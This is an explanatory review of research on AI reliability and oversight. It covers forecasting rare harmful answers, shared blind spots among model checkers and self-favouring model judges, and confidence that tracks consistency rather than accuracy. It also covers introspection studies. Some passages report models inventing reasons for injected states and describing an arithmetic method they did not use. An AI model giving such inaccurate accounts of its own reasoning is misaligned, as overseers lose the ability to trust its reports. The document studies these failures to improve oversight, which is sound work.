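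Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a query that gets a harmless answer almost every time may still have a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers measure this probability p for each test query and study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. They first convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

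ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b.

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. For the score that one query in n exceeds, the share is 1/n, so

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a 10^−4 probability of causing harm, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−3 probability. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries.

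| Number of queries | Expected highest p | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 10^−4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 10^−3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10^−2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10^−1.69 | 2.1% |

Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests they tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling and judging whole answers. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about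 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler statistical fit had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. More worryingly, its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

The formula and the Good-Turing estimate of how often something new will turn up both assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt their requests to the model and that users find new applications. A later paper on the same problem, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also takes the distribution of queries as given. Someone must also name the harmful behaviour before the test, so the forecast doesn't cover kinds of failure that nobody has listed.

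### Using a different kind of model as a check

Another outside check is to compare a model with one that learned differently. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, did this for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, tables of hospital data with four solved examples. They also trained XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, on 8,000 admissions from the same source.

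On 300 test patients, the language model was right 68% of the time and XGBoost 82%. The language model's stated confidence was consistently about 94%, and it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. XGBoost's confidence was more useful, even for judging the language model. Among the 105 patients for whom XGBoost was most confident, it was right 99% of the time and the language model only 65%, so when the two disagreed on these patients, the language model was almost always wrong.

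Dasula and colleagues then trained a third program to estimate whether the language model's answer was right. It used both models' confidence and how far they agreed on which five factors mattered most for the patient. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.53 for the language model's stated confidence, and the calibration error fell from 0.25 to 0.08. These results come from one small model and one task, and the researchers call the work preliminary. The method also needs a second model already trained on confirmed cases of the same kind.

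The comparison worked much less well in the other direction. XGBoost was wrong about 53 patients, and the language model was right about only 9 of them. If the two models' errors had been independent, the language model would have been right about 36. Both were wrong for 14.7% of all patients, whereas independent errors would give 0.177 × 0.317, or 5.6%. Both models had to rely on the same table, and some of these patients may have been impossible to classify from it.

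### Do the checkers share the blind spots?

The main objection to outside testing is that different checkers can miss the same errors. Suppose a checker misses 10% of a system's errors. If a second checker also misses 10%, independently of the first, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if the second misses half of the errors the first misses, together they miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, five times as many, even though each still catches 90% when tested alone. If no checker of the same kind can detect that shared 5%, adding more of them will never bring the figure below 5%.

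Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar language models' errors are. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. In the 71-model collection, this happened 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In the 349-model collection, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

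When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than chance would predict. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. Whatever its cause, the agreement distorts the results when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the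 same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree often, even if their errors are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

CAPA is 0 for models whose errors are unrelated and 1 for models that always agree. For two models that are each 90% accurate on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 0.81. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is about 0.46. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

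Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of that correlation arose because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

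They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, and using a different network design may not avoid it. The models in both studies date mostly from 2024 or earlier, so neither shows how much the mistakes of today's best systems overlap. But the trend gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent checkers.

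### What makes a second view independent

Two checkers are independent for a given kind of error if the second is no more likely to miss an error of that kind when the first has missed it. Choosing a second checker from a different company does not ensure this, but choosing one that uses a different source of information is more promising. A second network trained on the clinic's photographs would probably make many of the same errors as the first, while a pathologist examining a tissue sample can see things that photographs don't show.

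A second model can lose its independence as a check if it is told what the first relied on. Dasula and colleagues also told the language model which five factors XGBoost had relied on for each patient. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 75%, but the share of patients for whom both models ranked the same factor first rose from 1% to 82%. Sharing the evidence made the language model a better predictor but probably a worse check on XGBoost, because agreement between the two was now weaker evidence. An auditor who wants a second opinion should collect it before either model is given the other's reasoning.

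A less accurate checker can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger language models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two had initially differed most, although differences in accuracy explained part of this pattern. Whether a particular pair of checkers is independent needs to be measured on cases where a more reliable source has supplied the right answers.

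People can supply some of that independence. The workers in Beat the Machine had no special training, yet they knew of offensive pages that the classifier's builders had overlooked. A person can also order a biopsy or add a diagnosis missing from the list of labels, and record both in the system's published documentation. Research by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that people's answers vary more than models' do, at least on creative tasks. A group of people may therefore find more of a system's limits than an equal number of language models.

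But human checkers are slow and expensive, and they share some of the models' faults. Goel and colleagues cite research in which human judges, like language models, sometimes favoured longer texts or options in certain positions, and recruiters preferred candidates with skills like their own. They also cite an early finding that image classifiers trained on more data make mistakes more like people's. A person who believes a popular myth is unlikely to catch a chatbot repeating it. And as models improve, their remaining mistakes become harder for people to find, which makes it more tempting to leave the checking to other models.

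## Does a language model's confidence hold on unfamiliar questions?

Users can't check every answer a chatbot gives, so they would like its confidence to show which answers need checking. Developers can train that confidence on questions with known answers, but users also ask about subjects the training never covered. People who trust a model's internal signals expect most of the benefit to carry over to those subjects, while sceptics expect it to fail where users need it most. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK), a model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly. When trained on trivia, P(IK) was less reliable on maths and programming but still somewhat useful. Their results did not show which part of the signal carried over.

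### What models learn from their own mistakes

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They used ten small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, choosing from four or ten options without writing out any reasoning.

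The researchers kept whole topics out of training. For example, the medical training questions came from 18 categories, such as surgery and psychiatry, and the test questions from ophthalmology, physiology and skin. They chose the topics so that each model was about as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions.

The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. They then added an extra output and a small set of new parameters to each model, and trained both to predict this accuracy from the question and its options before the model answered.

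Before this training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. The correlation between these percentages and accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. After training, the correlation between the extra output and accuracy was 0.73 on the test topics. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the first figure comes from percentages the models wrote as text and the second from a number read directly from the network. Damani and colleagues likewise found that a model's stated confidence could be useless while its word probabilities were informative.

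Surprisingly, one Qwen model's trained confidence on the medical test questions was more closely correlated with its output consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Output consistency is how concentrated a model's answers are when it gets the same question repeatedly. The model's confidence was high when it reliably chose the right option, but also on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong one.

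### Why a firm mistake looks like knowledge

Consider a question about which part of the tongue can taste sweetness: the tip, the sides, the back or all of these. The right answer is all of these, but a popular myth says the tip. Yax and colleagues define output consistency as

1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. The table shows four models that might meet this question.

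| What the model has learned | Tip / sides / back / all | Accuracy | Output consistency | Accuracy it would forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | 1% / 1% / 1% / 97% | 97% | 0.88 | 94% |
| The fact, but weakly | 30% / 4% / 4% / 62% | 62% | 0.34 | 48% |
| Neither | 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| The myth | 97% / 1% / 1% / 1% | 1% | 0.88 | 94% |

The last column assumes that the model's answer probabilities are also its best estimate of which option is right. If it gives the tip a probability p₁, there is by its own lights a chance p₁ that the tip is right, in which case its accuracy is p₁. The same holds for the other options, so the forecast is

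p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄².

With four options, this sum cannot fall below 25%. To forecast an accuracy of 1%, the model would need information that its favourite option is wrong, and it would then normally favour another option. Similarly, Dawid's forecaster could not coherently expect to be miscalibrated.

The Qwen model in the medical test also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its real accuracy was lower on many questions. The training method didn't impose this limit, because the target was the true accuracy and lower predictions on those questions would have scored better. Yax and colleagues think the limit arises because a firmly learned falsehood and a firmly learned fact may produce the same internal state.

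### How far familiarity reaches

The result was the opposite when the same Qwen model trained on arithmetic. Its confidence on the test questions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, a category absent from training. But the training questions included additions and subtractions with one-digit numbers and multiplications by larger ones, so the test questions were not very different from those the model had trained on.

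To check whether familiarity explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every question set. They subtracted the correlation between confidence and consistency from the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so a positive score means that confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency. Models trained on arithmetic averaged +0.23 on arithmetic but −0.14 on the academic and medical questions. Models trained on either of those other subjects averaged −0.13 across all the sets, including arithmetic. The good results on arithmetic therefore depended on training on arithmetic and did not carry over to the other subjects.

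The researchers then used a separate network to measure how close each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning to the nearest training questions. As the distance grew, confidence matched accuracy less closely and output consistency more closely. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. A developer could not use this measure to tell reliably whether the confidence in a particular answer reflects accuracy or consistency.

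More training on the same questions did not solve the problem. In the academic and medical sets, confidence first came to follow consistency. With further training, it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test topics it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The models had learned how often they were right on the training questions and on very similar ones.

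The extra output and the answer probabilities both come from the end of the network, so the extra output could simply have been copying the probabilities. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained the models with the extra output halfway through the network. Its average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on the academic and medical questions, but it lost most of its special success on arithmetic. Information about how consistently a model will answer is therefore present well before the network produces its answer.

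These results support part of the case for internal signals. A signal that correlates at 0.81 with accuracy on medical topics left out of the confidence training would be useful to many users. But most of that signal seems to be output consistency, which anyone with access to the answer probabilities could compute without training. Output consistency, like semantic entropy, also misses mistakes that the model repeats.

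A developer could try to make fewer subjects unfamiliar by training a model's confidence on a wider range of questions, as Kadavath and colleagues did with some success. But in Yax and colleagues' experiment, training on 11 academic categories, from law to physics, was not enough for confidence to hold on history, philosophy and computer science. People will also ask about events and discoveries that come after training ends.

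People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, who found that people's confidence in what they see reflects how consistent their judgements are more closely than how accurate they are. If neither people nor models have independent access to the truth, consistency may be the best general guide they have to their own accuracy.

Yax and colleagues acknowledge that they ran small models, with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, in compressed form. A larger model might hold fewer false beliefs, or it might hold related facts that conflict with a false one. The models also had to choose an option without any reasoning steps that could have revealed such a conflict. Written reasoning could expose some firmly held mistakes, but it could equally produce more arguments for them.

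### Ambiguous question or missing knowledge?

A model that stops to reason also has to judge why a question is difficult. Some questions have no single answer because information is missing, such as how long a journey takes when the speed isn't given. Others have an answer that the model doesn't know. The user can fix the first problem by adding the speed, and the model may be able to fix the second by searching the web. If the model says only "I don't know", the user can't tell which of these would help.

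AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) is one of several tests that sort unanswerable questions into types, such as those with false premises or outdated information. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that these types describe the question and are the same for every model. They also wanted to test whether a model can recognise its own limits, which differ between models.

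Researchers gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. Some had no definite answer, including maths problems with necessary information removed. Others were answerable but difficult, such as olympiad maths problems and questions that normally require a web search, which the models could not use. A model could answer the question, label it "data uncertain" if it had no definite answer, or label it "model uncertain" if the answer was beyond the model's abilities.

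For each label, the researchers calculated an F1 score from 0 to 100, which is high only if a model uses the label on most of the questions where it is correct and seldom on the others. "Model uncertain" was the correct label if a question had an answer and the model failed to give it. Most models were better at recognising problems with the questions than at recognising their own limits. On the knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for "data uncertain" and 29.0 for "model uncertain". Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at recognising its limits, with scores of 74.2 and 67.4 respectively.

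Ren and colleagues also compared models with and without a thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. They report that thinking often makes models worse at identifying the source of their uncertainty. In the Qwen3 family, the effect of thinking on the scores for "model uncertain" depends on the kind of question.

| Qwen3 model, by parameters | Knowledge questions, without → with thinking | Maths problems, without → with thinking |
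|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.7 → 19.3 | 36.6 → 12.7 |
| 4 billion | 7.6 → 19.0 | 23.3 → 10.9 |
| 8 billion | 4.0 → 35.6 | 24.5 → 18.7 |
| 32 billion | 55.2 → 65.0 | 52.2 → 35.0 |
| 235 billion | 53.2 → 40.5 | 84.8 → 0.0 |

On maths problems, all five scores fell. The largest model's accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9% to 80.0%, but its thinking version never correctly identified a problem as too hard for it. On knowledge questions, three scores rose, one hardly changed and one fell. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may lead models to assume that a solution exists, and so to attribute their failures to the question. That would fit the maths results, since such training usually concentrates on maths, but the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

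Their attempted remedy gives some support to the idea that self-knowledge transfers. They rewrote maths problems to create uncertain cases and trained two small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, rewarding the right uncertainty label more than a wrong answer. All the training problems were mathematical, but the researchers report that the models also improved on the knowledge questions without becoming less accurate. This doesn't contradict Yax and colleagues. A model can learn to act on its uncertainty in one subject and then do so in another, but that would not help with mistakes it makes confidently.

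### Are newer models better at stopping?

Most of these experiments used small or older models. RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tested several of the leading models of 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if it was right and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

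The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with accuracy close to that of the radiologists, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate measure of deciding when to pass a case to a human.

The scoring shows how much these two abilities can differ. Each of the 200 cases is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 2,000. Suppose a model can diagnose 100 cases correctly. If it gives a fully confident wrong answer to each of the others, it loses the 1,000 points it gained and scores 0. If it answers "I don't know" to those instead, it scores 1,000 with the same knowledge of radiology.

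The CRASH Lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to diagnose nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

Even so, RadLE's penalty is mild by medical standards. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, it corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a model can gain points overall from confident diagnoses even if four in ten are wrong. Some of the leading models might do much worse at a threshold of 90%, but checking this would require the number of errors at each confidence level, which the published totals don't include. The lab has announced a full paper that will analyze the errors.

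Models have clearly become more accurate on Radiology's Last Exam. When *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) introduced the first version of the test in September 2025, the best model was right on about 30% of the cases and radiologists on 83%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. Gemini was still 32 points behind qualified radiologists on the first version but nearly level with the experts on the second. Since the model was the same, the smaller gap probably reflects a change in the cases or the expert panel.

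RadLE does not provide a similar history of how well models judge when not to answer, because its score combining accuracy with confidence is new in the second version. Other evidence is mixed. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers, because the model declines to answer more often. Grok 4.5 knows more than its predecessor but gives false answers significantly more often, because it is also more confident when it is wrong. Greater knowledge evidently doesn't improve a model's judgement about when to answer unless developers train for that too.

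Two broader studies support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026) summarises a preprint by Handler, Bedi and Shah, who tested five advanced models on medical questions. The models often answered before they had enough information, and telling them to be careful reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, most from 2025, and concluded that better reasoning does not necessarily bring better self-knowledge.

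In one of their tests, models got very hard expert questions and then had to say whether they knew how to solve them. The score is the share of questions on which a model's "yes" or "no" matched whether it answered correctly. A model that gets most of the questions wrong can therefore score well by always saying "no", much as Gemini 3 Flash could have scored well on trivia by always saying "yes".

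A confidence signal can be useful even when it misses some errors. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested Decision2Care, an agent that investigates a patient's case and proposes a diagnosis with a level of confidence. The agent kept about half of the cases and sent the rest to a clinician. Of its 71 wrong diagnoses, 67 were among the cases it sent for review. Sending a random half of the cases for review would have caught about 35.

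A rival system, MIRA-v2, works up each case five times and measures how much the diagnoses agree. At its usual setting, it kept 55% to 63% of the cases and sent 83% to 89% of its errors for review. The two systems did about equally well when they kept the same share of cases. Repeated attempts therefore disagreed on most of the errors in this test, which supports using output consistency to detect them. But the five attempts largely agreed on a wrong diagnosis in the remaining 11% to 17% of MIRA-v2's errors, so its check missed them.

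### An experiment that could settle the question

Both sides accept that a model can detect when its own answers vary. They disagree about the answers it gives consistently, so a decisive experiment should test only those. Researchers could ask a model each question 20 times, keep the questions on which at least 19 answers agree, and check whether the model's confidence is higher when the shared answer is right than when it is wrong.

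The test should use a current model that reasons before it answers. The model's developer would train its confidence on some subjects and test it on others, at several measured distances from the training questions. The questions should be open-ended and include popular myths and facts that have recently changed, and experts should confirm the answers. Outsiders could not easily run this test on a commercial model, because they don't know which subjects its confidence training covered.

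Suppose the test yields 2,000 firm answers on unfamiliar subjects, of which 200 are wrong. If confidence were unrelated to whether these answers were right, the AUROC would be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.02, so even a true value of 0.6 would be easy to distinguish from chance. The findings of Yax and colleagues suggest a result close to 0.5 on unfamiliar subjects and higher on familiar ones. A result of 0.7 on unfamiliar subjects would be strong evidence that models have information about their errors beyond the consistency of their answers.

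The researchers could also separate this ability from accuracy by asking the questions twice, first requiring an answer every time and then allowing "I don't know". Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 questions right when it has to answer. If it then withholds 60 of its 80 wrong answers and 20 of its 120 right ones, it avoids 75% of its errors but also loses 17% of its correct answers. A later model might get 150 right when it has to answer but withhold only 10 of its 50 wrong answers. Although more accurate, it would give 40 wrong answers when allowed to say "I don't know", twice as many as the earlier model.

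## Does a model know anything about itself that an observer could not learn?

A chatbot may decline a question because the question is hard for anyone, or because something in the model's own state indicates that its answer is doubtful. An observer can also recognise a hard question, so only the second case would involve privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an observer of its behaviour could not obtain equally well. If models had much privileged access, a developer could ask them about their limits instead of searching for failures one at a time.

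### Predicting one's own answers

A model's true statement about itself doesn't prove that it has information an observer couldn't get. A model might output "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" because people kept correcting its products during training, and another model could draw the same conclusion from the same corrections. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained two models to predict the behaviour of one of them, using the same examples for both. If that model predicts its own behaviour on new tasks more accurately than the other model does, it probably has some information that the examples don't contain.

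The researchers asked about properties of a model's short answers, such as the second character it would write when continuing a sentence, or whether it would pick the more profitable of two business decisions. They asked about a property because a model could predict the whole answer just by answering the original question. They didn't let the models write out any reasoning. They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six collections of tasks and tested it on six other collections.

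Before training, the models predicted their own short answers about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After training, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own short answers better than the other model could.

| What was predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
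| Whether hints or doubts from a user would sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. But GPT-3.5's advantage over other models in predicting itself was less than one percentage point, and Llama had no advantage in predicting its own tendency to give in to a user.

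A test of probabilities gives better evidence that the models used something outside the training record. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, but the record contains only the most likely letter, not its probability. On a task of this kind, Llama's predictions of its own probabilities were off by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after it. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was still off by 21.3 points when predicting Llama's probabilities.

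Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers partly followed the change, matching the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use a mechanism they call self-simulation. Asked for the second letter of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the length of a response or the main character in a story, since a network can't compute a long output in one step.

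If the explanation is right, this kind of self-knowledge would do little to expose blind spots. A model that has learned the myth about the tongue could predict perfectly that it will answer "the tip" and still have no sign that the answer is wrong. The confidence that Yax and colleagues trained has the same limitation. An observer can also find out what a model would answer by running it.

### A near copy as the observer

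Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o may have been a poor observer. Suppose Llama predicts its own behavior correctly 50% of the time, GPT-4o predicts Llama's behavior correctly 30% of the time, and a near copy of Llama does so 50% of the time. GPT-4o would then have done worse because it resembles Llama less, and an observer with the near copy could learn everything Llama can report.

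Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They deliberately included some that were almost identical, differing only in the random numbers used to start training.

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A language model gives every sentence a probability, so the researchers could measure its preference directly as

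ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2).

They then asked the model to say which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its replies should match them more closely than they match another model's.

For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between A's replies and B's probabilities. They used 294 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed. In simplified form, their analysis fits the equation

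correlation(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c,

where c counts only when A and B are the same model. Similarity is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. A positive c would mean that a model has an advantage in describing itself beyond the advantage any equally similar model would have.

They found no such advantage. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities slightly less well than that trend predicted. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in Wikipedia articles, news and two kinds of nonsense text, gave the same result. The models usually identified the grammatical sentence correctly in both their replies and their probabilities, so they weren't simply confused by the questions.

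The test may be hard to pass for a reason unrelated to introspection. "Which sentence is better English?" is a question about English, and a model can answer it well by applying the rules in grammar books, without consulting its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also gave their models no training in self-prediction, and the models in *Looking Inward* did poorly before they had such training. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since models may describe their own tendencies poorly by default but learn to do it better with training. Neither paper tested whether a model trained in self-prediction can beat a near copy that has had the same training.

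### Putting a concept into the network

Besides comparing models, a researcher can change something inside a model and see whether its description of itself changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this at Anthropic with a technique called concept injection.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. To find the numbers that stand for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers v, the concept vector. In a new conversation, Lindsey added this vector to the activations h at the same layer:

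new activations = h + s × v,

where s sets the strength of the injection. Nothing in the conversation mentioned dust. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the network and asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a language model reads what it has already written. If it first wrote about dust, it could notice the odd topic in its own text, as any reader could.

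Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of the nine models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts at the layer and injection strength that worked best. The model often failed to report weaker injections, and stronger ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. In one failure, an injection of "ocean" led the model to deny any injected thought and add that the ocean was calm. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

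Lindsey tested whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no". The share of "yes" answers did not rise. An injection might also make the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect something would give it a way to start. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it didn't need to claim detection to bring up dust. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

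When Lindsey injected vectors of random numbers that were much larger than the usual concept vectors, the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Noticing a disturbance and identifying it may therefore be separate abilities.

The model also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of the injected concept. A user who doesn't know what is wrong could not count on a useful answer to such a general question.

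Another experiment tested whether a model consults its earlier internal state without being told to look for anything. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for a word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it meant to say "bread", the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, the model more often said it had meant the answer, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the forced answer had no such effect, so the model must have used a trace of its state from before the answer.

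This is good evidence that reports can depend on internal states and also that they can be badly wrong about causes, since the model gave a false reason for a real trace of "bread".

Lindsey reports that failures are the norm, leaves the mechanism open, and does not claim that the models have human-like self-awareness or subjective experience. Lindsey also cautions that most details in the replies, such as how an injected thought supposedly feels, may be invented. The experiments put the models in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. When a model bases an answer on a false belief, there may be nothing like an injected vector for it to detect.

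How privileged this access is depends on the observer. Someone who sees only the conversation could not have known about the dust. A researcher who can record activations might identify the concept far more than 20% of the time. Lindsey favours a definition by Song and others, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or fewer resources. To meet that standard, a model would have to be more reliable than programs that read its activations using few resources, and concept injection does not make that comparison.

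### Why reporting knowledge need not mean looking inward

In 2025, Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic found that a version of Claude does something like what a librarian does who says "We have that book" after only recognising the author's name, without checking the shelf. They used circuit tracing, which follows how features inside a network strengthen or suppress one another as the network produces an answer.

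When someone asked about a person, a "can't answer" response was active by default. A separate signal, which responded to familiar names, switched it off. If the name was unknown, the default stayed on and the model declined to answer. But if the name was familiar and the model lacked the requested fact, the signal could still switch the default off, and the model then made up an answer.

The mechanism that judged whether a name was familiar seemed to work separately from those that retrieved facts about the person. A statement such as "I don't know who that is" can therefore be right most of the time without the model inspecting what it has stored. This separation also suggests where confident errors will cluster. For example, a chatbot's training text might discuss a common drug thousands of times but never mention its interaction with a rare one. The common drug's name would be familiar,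 and such a mechanism would not detect that the interaction was missing. Testers could look for these errors by asking obscure questions about well-known subjects.

A model's explanation of its reasoning can be just as disconnected from its actual computation. When the researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its training text contains many explanations of that method, written by people who used it, and no descriptions of the two paths. The false explanation did no harm here because the sum was right, but it would matter if an auditor relied on a model's account of its method to decide which sums it might get wrong.

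The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports a related finding from Anthropic that Claude used one mechanism to produce the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected mechanism to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. This is a problem for any method in which a model grades its own answers, such as Kadavath and colleagues' P(True), because the mechanism that produces the grade might not be the one that produced the answer, though the grade may still be useful.

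A model may be unable to describe some of its internal states. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the model had to copy out a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In Claude Opus 4.1, the concept was clearly present in the middle layers but had faded to its normal level by the last one, so it did not affect the text. In older models it persisted to the last layer. The injection experiments also worked better for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" than for other kinds of word.

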